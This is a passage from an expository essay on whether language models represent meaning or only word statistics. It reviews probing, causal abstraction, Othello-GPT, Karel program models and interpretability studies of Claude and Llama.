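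Ten attempts at one prompt are weak evidence, though, and a system that confuses the arrangement may still represent the objects. We can also learn little about the image models of 2026 from a result for DALL-E 2. A fairer test of any model would compare prompts that use the same words in different arrangements, such as "a red ball on a blue pyramid" and "a blue ball on a red pyramid". If a model repeatedly succeeded with unusual combinations, that would be evidence that it doesn't rely only on which words appear in a caption, but developers may since have trained their models on many such scenes.

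Titus also considers a difficulty that images raise for her view. A picture of a dollar bill can share the bill's shape, while the word "dollar" looks nothing like it. If the picture and the bill both have 90-degree corners, a system that tracks the corners in pictures may also be tracking a property of dollar bills. The line between statistics of occurrence and meaning is therefore less clear for images than for text.

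She gives three reasons to think this overlap does not help much. First, an image cannot share most properties, such as being a cat or riding a skateboard. Second, even a dollar bill's corners often look different in pictures, since a bill photographed at an angle appears as a trapezoid and one painted in the style of Salvador Dalí might have no sharp corners. Third, a system that tracked corners in images would do so whether or not they matched the object's corners, so the object's real shape would make no difference to how the system worked.

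The varied appearance of dollar bills could also support the opposite conclusion. A rectangle seen from a given angle produces a predictable trapezoid, so a system might draw bills from many angles more efficiently by representing their real shape and the viewpoint separately. Whether any image model does this is an empirical question. Titus's last reason also sets too strict a standard, because even a stuck fuel gauge represents the fuel level. A state can represent something even if the system cannot detect when the two don't match, provided that the system uses the state because they usually do.

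## How to test whether an internal state is used for what it means

Titus's criterion concerns what causes a system's behaviour, so testing it requires examining the system's internal states. Researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a property off a model's activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a translation model that accepts both English and French. To find out whether the model's first layer carries information about the input's language, researchers train a probe to classify the layer's activations as "English" or "French", adjusting it after each mistake. If the probe's error rate settles at a low level, the activations correlate with the input's language and so carry information about it.

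### What a probe leaves open

A probe can succeed even if the rest of the model ignores the information. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, show this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Its three hidden units compute

*h*₁ = *x* + *y*, *h*₂ = *x* + *y* + *z*, *h*₃ = *z*,

and its output is simply *h*₂. Given 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3. A probe could read *x* + *y* off the first unit perfectly. But if we change that unit from 3 to 9, the output is still 6. The first unit carries information about the sum in the way that a tree's rings carry information about its age.

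It can also be unclear what information the probe detects. Yetman discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. On six sets of statements, the probes were right between 72 and 97 per cent of the time. When the researchers negated the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. They concluded that the probes were probably detecting some other feature that accompanied truth in the original statements. A probe for Texas might similarly respond to a pattern of word occurrence common in passages about Texas.

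A powerful probe may compute a property itself that the model's later layers could not extract. Researchers therefore prefer small probes, and some also train the same probe on random labels. If it learns those just as well, its success with the real labels is little evidence about the model. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the information may be there in a form that the probe can't read.

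### Harding's three conditions

In 2023 Jacqueline Harding proposed that a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property if it carries information about that property, the model uses the information to perform the task in question, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. A car's fuel gauge meets much the same conditions. A probe tests only the first of Harding's conditions. To test the second, researchers need to intervene by setting an internal state to a chosen value and observing the effect on the output. If corrupting the information in a pattern makes the model worse at the task, that is evidence that the model was using it.

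An intervention with no effect doesn't prove that the model didn't use the state, because a backup mechanism may produce the same output when researchers disable the original one. The same activations may also carry information about several properties, so if an intervention impairs performance, it is unclear which property's information was needed. Harding's solution to this second problem is to check that a probe for one property still works after researchers change the information about another.

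This control bears on the dispute about word statistics. Ideally, researchers would change the information a state carries about Texas while preserving its information about the words that usually surround "Texas". This may be very hard because the two are closely correlated.

The condition about misrepresentation raises a different difficulty, because what seems to be an error can also be described as correct. Suppose a network that compares shapes treats one particular square and one particular diamond as the same. We could say that an internal state misrepresents them as the same, or that it correctly represents "the same, or else this square and this diamond". Geiger and colleagues, including Harding, point out in a 2025 paper on computational explanation that the second description fits the network more exactly. To call the response an error, we must prefer a simpler description that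 fits slightly less well. They suggest that this could be reasonable if the simpler description is better for making predictions, or if a larger system treats the response as an error and tends to correct it.

### Yetman on representations and look-up tables

Yetman thinks four conditions are together sufficient for representation: the state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He does not require that the state could be wrong. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure, but failure can have other causes, since someone who holds an accurate map upside down will also get lost. Misrepresentation also doesn't always lead to failure. Someone who drives only on motorways may do well with a map that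 shows everything else incorrectly.

He uses these conditions to ask whether language models process representations or only perform "stochastic table look-up", retrieving stored responses with an element of chance. A table has no answer for an input it doesn't contain, so success on new inputs counts against table look-up. For example, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model 60 pairings of colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time. They then reassigned the names so that individual pairings were wrong but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model could hardly have memorised these altered pairings from its training text, yet it did about as well, at 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when the pairings were random.

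Yetman concludes that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models. He lists Titus among the writers who favour something like a look-up table, but her view doesn't depend on one, because a system can use word statistics to respond to sentences that are new to it.

One of Yetman's own examples shows how little his conclusion implies about meaning. He imagines a translation program that groups words by pairs of letters. After learning to translate "kitten" as "chaton", it also outputs "chaton" for the unfamiliar word "kitty", which shares several of the same letter pairs. Yetman argues that the stored letter pairs are plausibly representations of features of the input, though critics of language models might see this as a looser kind of look-up. A system can therefore use representations, in his sense, that concern only spelling. He explicitly leaves open whether language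 models represent merely features of text or also features of the wider world. If a model represents only where words occur, his conclusion and the Statistical Hypothesis could both be true.

### Causal abstraction

Titus's criterion also requires more than a single state with an effect on the output. The way one state leads to another has to respect what the states mean. Causal abstraction is a method of testing for this kind of structure, by comparing a network with a simple causal model of how it might work. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the general theory. In outline, the comparison has four steps:

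1. State a simple causal model, *H*. It consists of some variables, their possible values, and a rule for working out each variable from others.
2. Propose an alignment map, *τ*, which says which internal states of the network, *L*, count as which values of the variables in *H*. The map can ignore some units, combine several units into one variable, and treat several patterns of activation as the same value.
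3. Match the interventions. If *i* is an intervention on the network, *ω*(*i*) is the corresponding intervention on the simple model.
4. Run both and compare the results.

The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if

*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* that has a counterpart in the simple model. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the simple model's terms. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the simple model. The two routes must lead to the same place.

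The most common way to make the comparison is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and copy the activations from some part of the network. Then they run the network on another input, the base, and replace the activations in the same part with the copied ones. This has the advantage of using only values that the network produces on real inputs.

We can apply this test to the network that adds three numbers. A natural hypothesis is that it adds *x* and *y* first and then adds *z*. If this is right, and the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), copying the first sum from the source into the base run should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The first hidden unit holds 9 for the source, but copying this 9 leaves the output at 6, so the unit fails the test even though a probe would read the sum from it perfectly.

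### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues (2025) work through a case in which the match is exact. The task comes from research on animals and children. A participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs have the same relation between their objects. The answer is yes if both pairs contain matching objects or neither does, and no if only one does.

The simple model is a circuit with four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, each 0 or 1. *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ and *A*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and *B*₂ does the same for *A*₃ and *A*₄. The answer, *C*, is 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

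The network has no unit that simply says "same" or "different". Its first hidden layer takes differences between inputs and replaces negative numbers with 0:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁),
*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

If *a* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *b* = *h*₃ + *h*₄, then *a* and *b* are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs. The second hidden layer holds max(0, *a* − *b*), max(0, *b* − *a*), *a* and *b*. The network multiplies these four numbers by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds them up, and again replaces a negative total with 0. Three inputs show what happens:

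| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Total | Output | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (both pairs match) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (yes) |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (one pair matches) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 (no) |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 (neither matches) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 (yes) |

An output of 0 therefore counts as yes, and a positive output counts as no. If the last two weights were −1 instead of −0.99, the total in the middle row would be 0 and the output would wrongly count as yes.

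The alignment map matches *B*₁ with the first two hidden units and *B*₂ with the other two. A pair of hidden units counts as 1 if its two numbers are equal. The map does not include the second hidden layer.

Now we use (0, 0, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source. In the source, the first two hidden units hold 1 and 0, because the first pair of inputs differs. When we copy these values into the base, its first hidden layer changes from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 1). The total becomes −1.98, the output becomes 0, and the network's answer changes from no to yes. The circuit predicts the same change, because setting *B*₁ to 0 makes it equal to *B*₂, which is already 0, so *C* becomes 1.

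If we use (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source instead, the copied values are 0 and 1 rather than 1 and 0, but the answer is again yes. The vehicle has changed while its assigned content has stayed the same. The swap also produces a misrepresentation. The hidden units now stand for "different" although the first two inputs are equal, so the network gives the wrong answer.

There are 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, which makes 256 possible swaps. The output depends only on whether *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, so it is enough to check the four combinations of those values. In all four, the output agrees with the circuit.

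Trained networks are rarely organized this neatly. When researchers trained a network on this task, they found no group of units that matched *B*₁ directly, but they found the circuit after rotating the activations of a hidden layer. An example from Geiger and colleagues shows why a rotation can help. Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no facts in two units, but tilted by 20 degrees. The units hold about 0.94 and −0.34 if only the first fact is true, and 0.34 and 0.94 if only the second is true. Copying only the first unit's value from the second case into the first gives 0.34 and −0.34, which corresponds to no combination of the two facts. Researchers can instead rotate the values back, change one fact, and rotate them forward again. More complicated transformations make a match easier to find, so finding one is less informative.

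Millière and Buckner note that in large networks, researchers aim for an approximate match. One measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the network and the simple model give the same output. It can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reports a version of BERT that consistently did very well on a logical inference task but had very low interchange intervention accuracy at the places tested. BERT may have stored the relevant information elsewhere, but its correct answers did not show that it computed them in the hypothesised way.

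### The 2021 study of BERT

Chris Potts suggested in a 2022 talk that causal abstraction could support the claim that models such as BERT and GPT-3 have semantic understanding. Titus agrees that the method is promising. The main evidence she considers is Potts's 2021 study with Geiger, Lu and Icard.

In the study's task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A program generated the sentences from a template, using 100 nouns, 100 verbs, 100 adjectives and 100 adverbs. Geiger and colleagues used the hardest version of the task, in which the training examples contain only just enough information for a simple logical program to solve the remaining examples.

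BERT got 88.5 per cent of the test questions right after training on the task. A BiLSTM, an older type of network that started from random values, got 46.3 per cent. In 2019, Geiger, Potts and two colleagues had reached 80.2 per cent with a network built around the structure of these sentences.

The hypothesised causal model compares the two sentences in stages, following their grammatical structure. It first computes how the nouns are related, then the noun phrases, and so on up to the whole sentences. To find out whether BERT did the same, the researchers tested one stage at a time, checking whether BERT computed the relation at that stage and used it to reach its answer.

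Suppose the base is "every baker eats some stale bread" followed by "every baker eats some bread". The first sentence implies the second, because stale bread is a kind of bread. In the source, the object is "chair" in the first sentence and "old chair" in the second, so the second object is a kind of the first. If we copy this relation into the base, the causal model changes its answer from "implies" to "neither", since eating some bread doesn't imply eating stale bread. The researchers copied BERT's activations from the source into the base and checked whether BERT's answer changed in the same way.

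Geiger and colleagues used 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tried every ordered pair, about a million swaps for each stage and location. Because they did not expect a perfect match, they looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer. A group of 100 examples would need 9,900 successful swaps. For BERT, they found a group covering a significant number of examples for almost every stage of the causal model. The groups for the BiLSTM were much smaller. They conclude that BERT partially realises the hypothesised structure.

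This measure is strict in requiring every swap in a group to succeed, but it is lenient in other ways. The researchers chose the group and the location after seeing the results, much as Nguyen chose the best of his 378 rules. A group also needed only one swap that was predicted to change the answer, and in the rest the answer could be predicted to stay the same. However, the BiLSTM went through the same selection and did much worse, so leniency alone does not explain BERT's result.

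The study also shows that interventions can be much more selective than probes. Probes detected information about the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location they examined, but interventions changed the answer in the predicted way at only a few of those locations. The best match was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object.

### Whether a statistical model would fit as well

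Titus first objects that the researchers did not rule out a rival causal model based on word statistics. BERT could match more than one causal model well, so she thinks they would have to show that a model whose steps respect meaning explains BERT better than one whose steps follow patterns of word occurrence.

The network that compares two pairs shows why this demand is fair. For inputs of 0 and 1, two numbers are equal exactly when their sum is 0 or 2, so every swap would come out the same if *B*₁ were about the sum. To choose between the two descriptions, we need inputs on which they differ. Both (5, 5) and (3, 7) add up to 10, but the first gives hidden values of (0, 0) and the second gives (0, 4). The units therefore respond to the difference between the numbers, not their sum.

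A similar comparison is possible for BERT. Yetman cites 2019 research in which BERT, on a different set of inference problems, relied partly on word overlap, treating a sentence as implying anything built from its own words. A rival causal model could have a variable for whether the second sentence contains a word missing from the first. It would make the same prediction as the logical model for the stale bread swap, because "old" appears only in the source's second sentence, so that swap alone could not distinguish the two models.

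But the two models' predictions differ if we replace "some" with "no". "Every baker eats no stale bread" does not imply "every baker eats no bread", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. After the swap, the relation runs from "bread" to "stale bread", and eating no bread implies eating no stale bread. The logical model therefore predicts a change from "neither" to "implies", and the overlap model predicts the opposite change.

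Since BERT did well on a test full of words such as "no" and "not every", simple word overlap probably can't explain its answers. A defender of the Statistical Hypothesis could propose a subtler pattern, but would have to specify it well enough to predict the results of new swaps. The objection is right that the study lacks a comparison with a statistical model, but it doesn't show that such a model would do better.

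Another limitation of the task makes the result less relevant to words such as "dog" or "Texas". The task treats any two different nouns in matching positions as unrelated in meaning, and does the same for verbs, adjectives and adverbs. BERT only had to notice whether these words were identical, so it could have solved every problem without knowing what bakers or bread are. At best, the study is evidence about sensitivity to the logical roles of words such as "every", "some" and "not".

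### Whether labelled training explains the result

Titus also objects that the researchers had fine-tuned BERT, giving it further training on labelled examples of the very structure they were looking for. She thinks the interesting claim is that models become sensitive to meaning merely by learning to predict text. Nobody could label every property of meaning that a chatbot might need.

The way BERT was trained strengthens this objection. It was given the correct answers for pairs of whole sentences and the correct relations between the smaller phrases inside them. These relations were the variables the researchers later looked for. When BERT was trained without the labelled phrases, its test accuracy fell from 88.5 to 54.5 per cent, about the same as that of a much simpler network that ignores word order.

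The labels don't fully explain the result. They gave BERT the relation between two phrases shown on their own, but they did not require it to compute the same relation while reading whole sentences, or to use that relation as a step towards its answer. The BiLSTM also trained on labelled phrases and still failed. BERT's earlier training, in which it learned to predict missing words from a large amount of ordinary text, may have helped. But the two networks also differ in design, so we can't tell from this comparison how much that training contributed.

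When Titus wrote, she knew of no causal abstraction analysis of GPT-3 or its successors. Researchers have since intervened on models without fine-tuning them on labels for the structure they were looking for. Yetman describes a small model that learned to continue transcripts of Othello games. When researchers altered its internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed accordingly. Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite studies of pretrained language models that look for causal variables involved in arithmetic, factual recall and grammar, among other things.

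This later work answers much of the second objection. In the Othello case, the researchers trained a probe on labelled boards, but they trained the model only on sequences of moves. Predicting sequences can therefore be enough for a network to develop an internal state that it uses in a structured way. The example is weaker evidence about the meanings of words, since a transcript of Othello moves contains no words.

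Some experiments on language models involve words but test less structure. Yetman describes one in which researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set it to ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even identified itself as the bridge. The pattern clearly affects what the model writes, but a pattern that tracked only which words tend to appear near "Golden Gate" could also make the model mention the bridge, so the first objection still applies.

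## What experiments inside models have found

Meaning and word occurrence are hard to separate in ordinary text, so some researchers train a small model on artificial sequences. They know exactly what the sequences describe, and can work out what the model should output after they change one of its internal states.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known model of this kind is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on records of Othello games (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole board, not just the previous move, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out.

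Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start of an Othello game. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, so a token such as "E3" contained no information about which squares were next to E3. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time after.

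Memorising games cannot explain this. There are four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one of them, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. The best probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so the activations carried information about the board. This information could still be a by-product of learning only which moves tend to follow which others, in which case changing it should have no orderly effect. If the model used the information to choose its moves, changing it should make the model predict moves that are legal on the changed board.

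To test this, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the change in later layers because those layers would otherwise have used unchanged information. If the edited board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it adds two errors to the count.

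On 1,000 test positions, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it, when scored against the edited board. On another 1,000 positions, the edited board was one that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

The impossible boards are the strongest part of the evidence. No game in the training data led to any of them, so the model could not have learned which moves usually follow them. A statistical explanation could still be that the model combined smaller patterns from different games, but those patterns would have to change with the state of each square much as the rules of Othello require, which would make them hard to distinguish from a record of the board.

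### What later work found in the same model

The model represents the board more simply than Li and colleagues thought. They had also tried linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, but these were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the probes had been trained on the wrong categories. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the same black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. With these categories, linear probes were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time.

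This allowed a simpler intervention. If *x* is the model's activation vector and *v* is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", then replacing *x* with

*x* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength of the change, should hand the square to the player about to move. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Using the direction for "empty" to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The result is also a warning about negative findings. Someone who had looked only for black and white with linear probes could have concluded that the model had no usable record of the board.

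Wattenberg had also worked on the original study, so this was only partly an outside check. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and reported near-perfect results from editing the model's internal representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of artificial games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. A program could align the models' internal representations with up to 99 per cent accuracy without any correct pairs to learn from.

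The internal board does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became correct. Few squares are empty by then, and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Editing the internal board still worked at this stage, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough guess in its early layers and refines it using the board.

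Later work shows that many of the steps are small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit, found by earlier researchers, whose rule is roughly to count B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule does not check whose disc is on D4, so other parts of the model must correct it when it is wrong. Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. In the sixth of the eight layers (layer 5 in the paper's numbering), short rules about the state of the board described 913 of the 2,048 units well.

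They also switched off the units that matched one pattern that makes a move legal. They then compared positions containing that pattern with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Excluding squares near the centre, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the positions with the pattern and 0.76 per cent of the others. The effect was selective, but in most cases the move kept much of its probability, so other mechanisms must also have supported it.

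Othello-GPT's collection of partial rules counts against the idea that it found one compact procedure for playing legally. Some people also take such a collection as evidence that a model has no real grasp of the game, but an ordinary Othello program also makes many small checks, one square and one direction at a time. Whether a model meets Titus's functioning criterion depends on what its rules respond to. Most of the rules that Singh and colleagues describe depend on who holds certain squares, which the model has to work out from the whole series of moves.

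### Programs that move a robot

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used Karel, a simple programming language in which commands such as "move" and "turnRight" control a robot on a grid. Unlike Othello moves, which describe a board, these commands are instructions that someone could follow. Each command has a precise meaning, which is the change it makes to the robot or the grid.

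Researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, showing a robot's surroundings before and after the program ran. The model never saw the stages in between. By the end of training, when given five new pairs, it wrote a program that produced all five results 92.4 per cent of the time.

Jin and Rinard then tested whether the model's activations carried information about those unseen stages. As the model wrote each command, they used probes to predict which direction the robot would now be facing, how far it would be from its starting point and whether there would be an obstacle in front of it. The largest probe's accuracy, averaged over the three predictions, was 82.3 per cent. Over the second half of the model's training, probe accuracy rose closely in step with the model's ability to write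 correct programs.

However, even if the activations contained only a list of the commands written so far, a probe trained on the right answers could learn what each command does and track the robot itself. To test whether this had happened, the researchers changed what the commands meant. In one version, they swapped the meanings of "turnLeft" and "turnRight". In another, they gave all five commands new meanings, so that "turnRight" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They then worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to find this in the same activations.

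If the activations contained only the commands, a probe should learn one set of meanings about as well as another. If they already contained the robot's position under the original meanings, the new probes should do worse. The scores for the robot's current state were:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
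| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes always did worse. They did only slightly worse when left and right were swapped, but we would expect this if the activations record the robot's true path, because the new path is roughly a mirror image of the true one and a probe could work it out from that.

The larger falls in the last column are harder to interpret. When all the commands are changed, four of the five turn the robot, so its direction changes more often and may be harder to predict. The original meanings also have an advantage, because the model's input includes the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings but not under the new ones. A probe could use that information even if the model had never followed the robot's path.

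Jin and Rinard call their method an intervention, but it changes what the probe has to find and leaves the model unchanged. It gives evidence that the activations carry information about the robot. Unlike the Othello edits, it does not test whether the model uses that information to choose its next command. Jin and Rinard have released their code, so others can repeat the experiment and add such a test.

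They also suggest that the activations contain information about commands the model has not yet written, but the evidence for this is weaker. For the state one command ahead, the best probe was right 79.2 per cent of the time, while guessing that nothing would change was right 83.9 per cent of the time. For two commands ahead, the best probe did slightly better than that guess, at 77.3 per cent against 75.6.

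### Replacing Texas with California

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues applied this approach to a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is much harder to study than Othello-GPT because a single unit usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate much of the model's processing using 30 million "features", each active only for a fairly narrow range of inputs. They labelled features by reading the texts in which they were active. For example, they put features active for Texas into a "Texas" group.

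Tracing how each group of features influenced the others on the Dallas prompt showed that the "Dallas" features activated the "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" a more likely output. Another path led from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

These connections belonged to the imitation network, so the researchers tested them by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

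If Claude had relied only on a direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin", replacing the intermediate state should not have produced the capital of California. The swap is therefore good evidence that Claude can take two steps and that the first affects the second. It is weaker evidence that the intermediate state is about a place, because a state that tracked passages about California would also make "Sacramento" more likely after the word "capital", as the Statistical Hypothesis would predict.

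Similar swaps worked for places other than American states, such as China and the Byzantine Empire, though some needed a stronger intervention. The researchers suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into the mechanism that handles states. This makes it less likely that Claude has a single procedure that treats every territory alike.

The same study found evidence that Claude plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the word Claude was likely to end with, but only when the researchers did this at the line break.

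This is evidence that a model trained to predict the next word can also prepare later words. However, rhyme depends on how words sound rather than what they mean, so a state that represents the word "rabbit" could guide the line without representing the animal. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are successes. The Dallas result therefore establishes that this mechanism exists in at least one case, but not that Claude usually works this way. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic has not released Claude's parameters, but they can apply similar methods to models with public parameters.

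### Features shared across languages

Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that are active for the same ideas in English, French and Chinese. When asked for the opposite of "small" in each language, the model used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites, together with other features that determined the language of the answer. A model that tracked only which words occur together within each language might instead have separate mechanisms for each one.

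The researchers then suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. In each of the three languages, Claude answered with a word similar in meaning to "small". So these synonym features were not tied to English words, and they affected the French and Chinese answers as their label predicted.

This rules out a simple version of the Statistical Hypothesis in which the model tracks the words of each language separately. But the alignment of English and German word vectors suggests that patterns of occurrence can themselves reveal which words correspond. A defender of the hypothesis could say that training merged similar patterns from different languages because this saved space, but would then have to explain why the merged states support an operation such as finding an opposite.

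### Tracking what characters believe

The Dallas prompt relies on a fact that the model learned in training, but a story can contain facts that nobody has written before. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) examines how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answers questions about such stories. In one example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Bob believes is in the bottle.

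They found that the model labels characters, objects and contents by their order in the story. Bob might have the label "first character" and the bottle "first object". The activations for "beer" carry both labels, because the beer goes with Bob and the bottle. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, later layers match their labels to those in the story and retrieve "beer". If the story says that Carla can see what Bob is doing, another label links the two characters, and the model can use information about Bob's actions to answer questions about Carla's beliefs.

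To test this account, the researchers copied activations from one story into another. If the model uses the labels, copying a label should make it retrieve a different drink from the story, the one that matches the copied label. This should not happen if the model relies only on which names and drinks often occur together. The results supported the use of labels.

The mechanism uses relations that the story has just set up, so it goes well beyond simple word association. But labels such as "first character" record the order in which words appear, which is a formal property of the text. Such a label stands for Bob only if its role in the mechanism gives it that content. The model might answer many of these questions by tracking who did what and who could see it, without a general concept of belief. Since Llama's parameters are public, other researchers can test the mechanism on different kinds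 of story.

### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of a more general kind of internal state in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models. They looked for activations that make a model likely to say a certain word at some point, not necessarily next.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. If *h* stands for the activations, *ℓ* for the layer, and *t* and *t′* for the two positions, the method computes the average

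*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t′* / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

over many positions in 1,000 pieces of text. Applying this average to a new set of activations gives a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because a state might make the model say "Texas" in one sentence for reasons peculiar to that sentence. The method looks for states that make "Texas" more likely across many contexts.

When the researchers asked Claude to count to five and "introspect deeply", it simply counted. But the list of words for its intermediate layers included "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In other examples, the lists reflected a bug in some code and the function of a protein that Claude had seen only as a sequence of letters.

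Only a few of these word-related states are strongly active at once, and the researchers call their combinations the "J-space". When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and interpreted its input, but it did worse at complex reasoning that it had to do without writing down the steps. They compare the J-space to a "global workspace", a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many processes. They take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

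The suppression result matters for Titus's requirement that content *typically* drives a system's behaviour. If the states in the J-space have content, that content seems to affect the model's harder reasoning much more than its ordinary fluency. Most of what impresses people about a chatbot's prose might then come from other processes. But those processes may also involve content that the method misses, because it finds only states that correspond to words the model might say, mainly single tokens.

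Another experiment tested whether what a model is ready to say affects what it does. The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, although the researchers had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing the corresponding states undid most of the improvement.

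This links the states to behaviour, but the method identifies each state by a word that the state makes more likely. As with the "California" features, a state that makes "honest" more likely might only track the kind of passage where people use the word.

Anthropic invited outside scientists to comment on the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discussed it from the perspective of the brain theory that inspired it, which they had helped develop. They exchanged questions with Jack Lindsey during the research, and some of the later findings addressed their questions. This was closer to expert review than to independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article for general readers, reproduces a small example on an open model, which checks the method but not the main results for Claude.

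### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Other experiments have found that correct answers can come from piecemeal mechanisms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied how several open language models solve short arithmetic problems. They identified the parts of each model that most affected its answers, then examined individual units in those parts.

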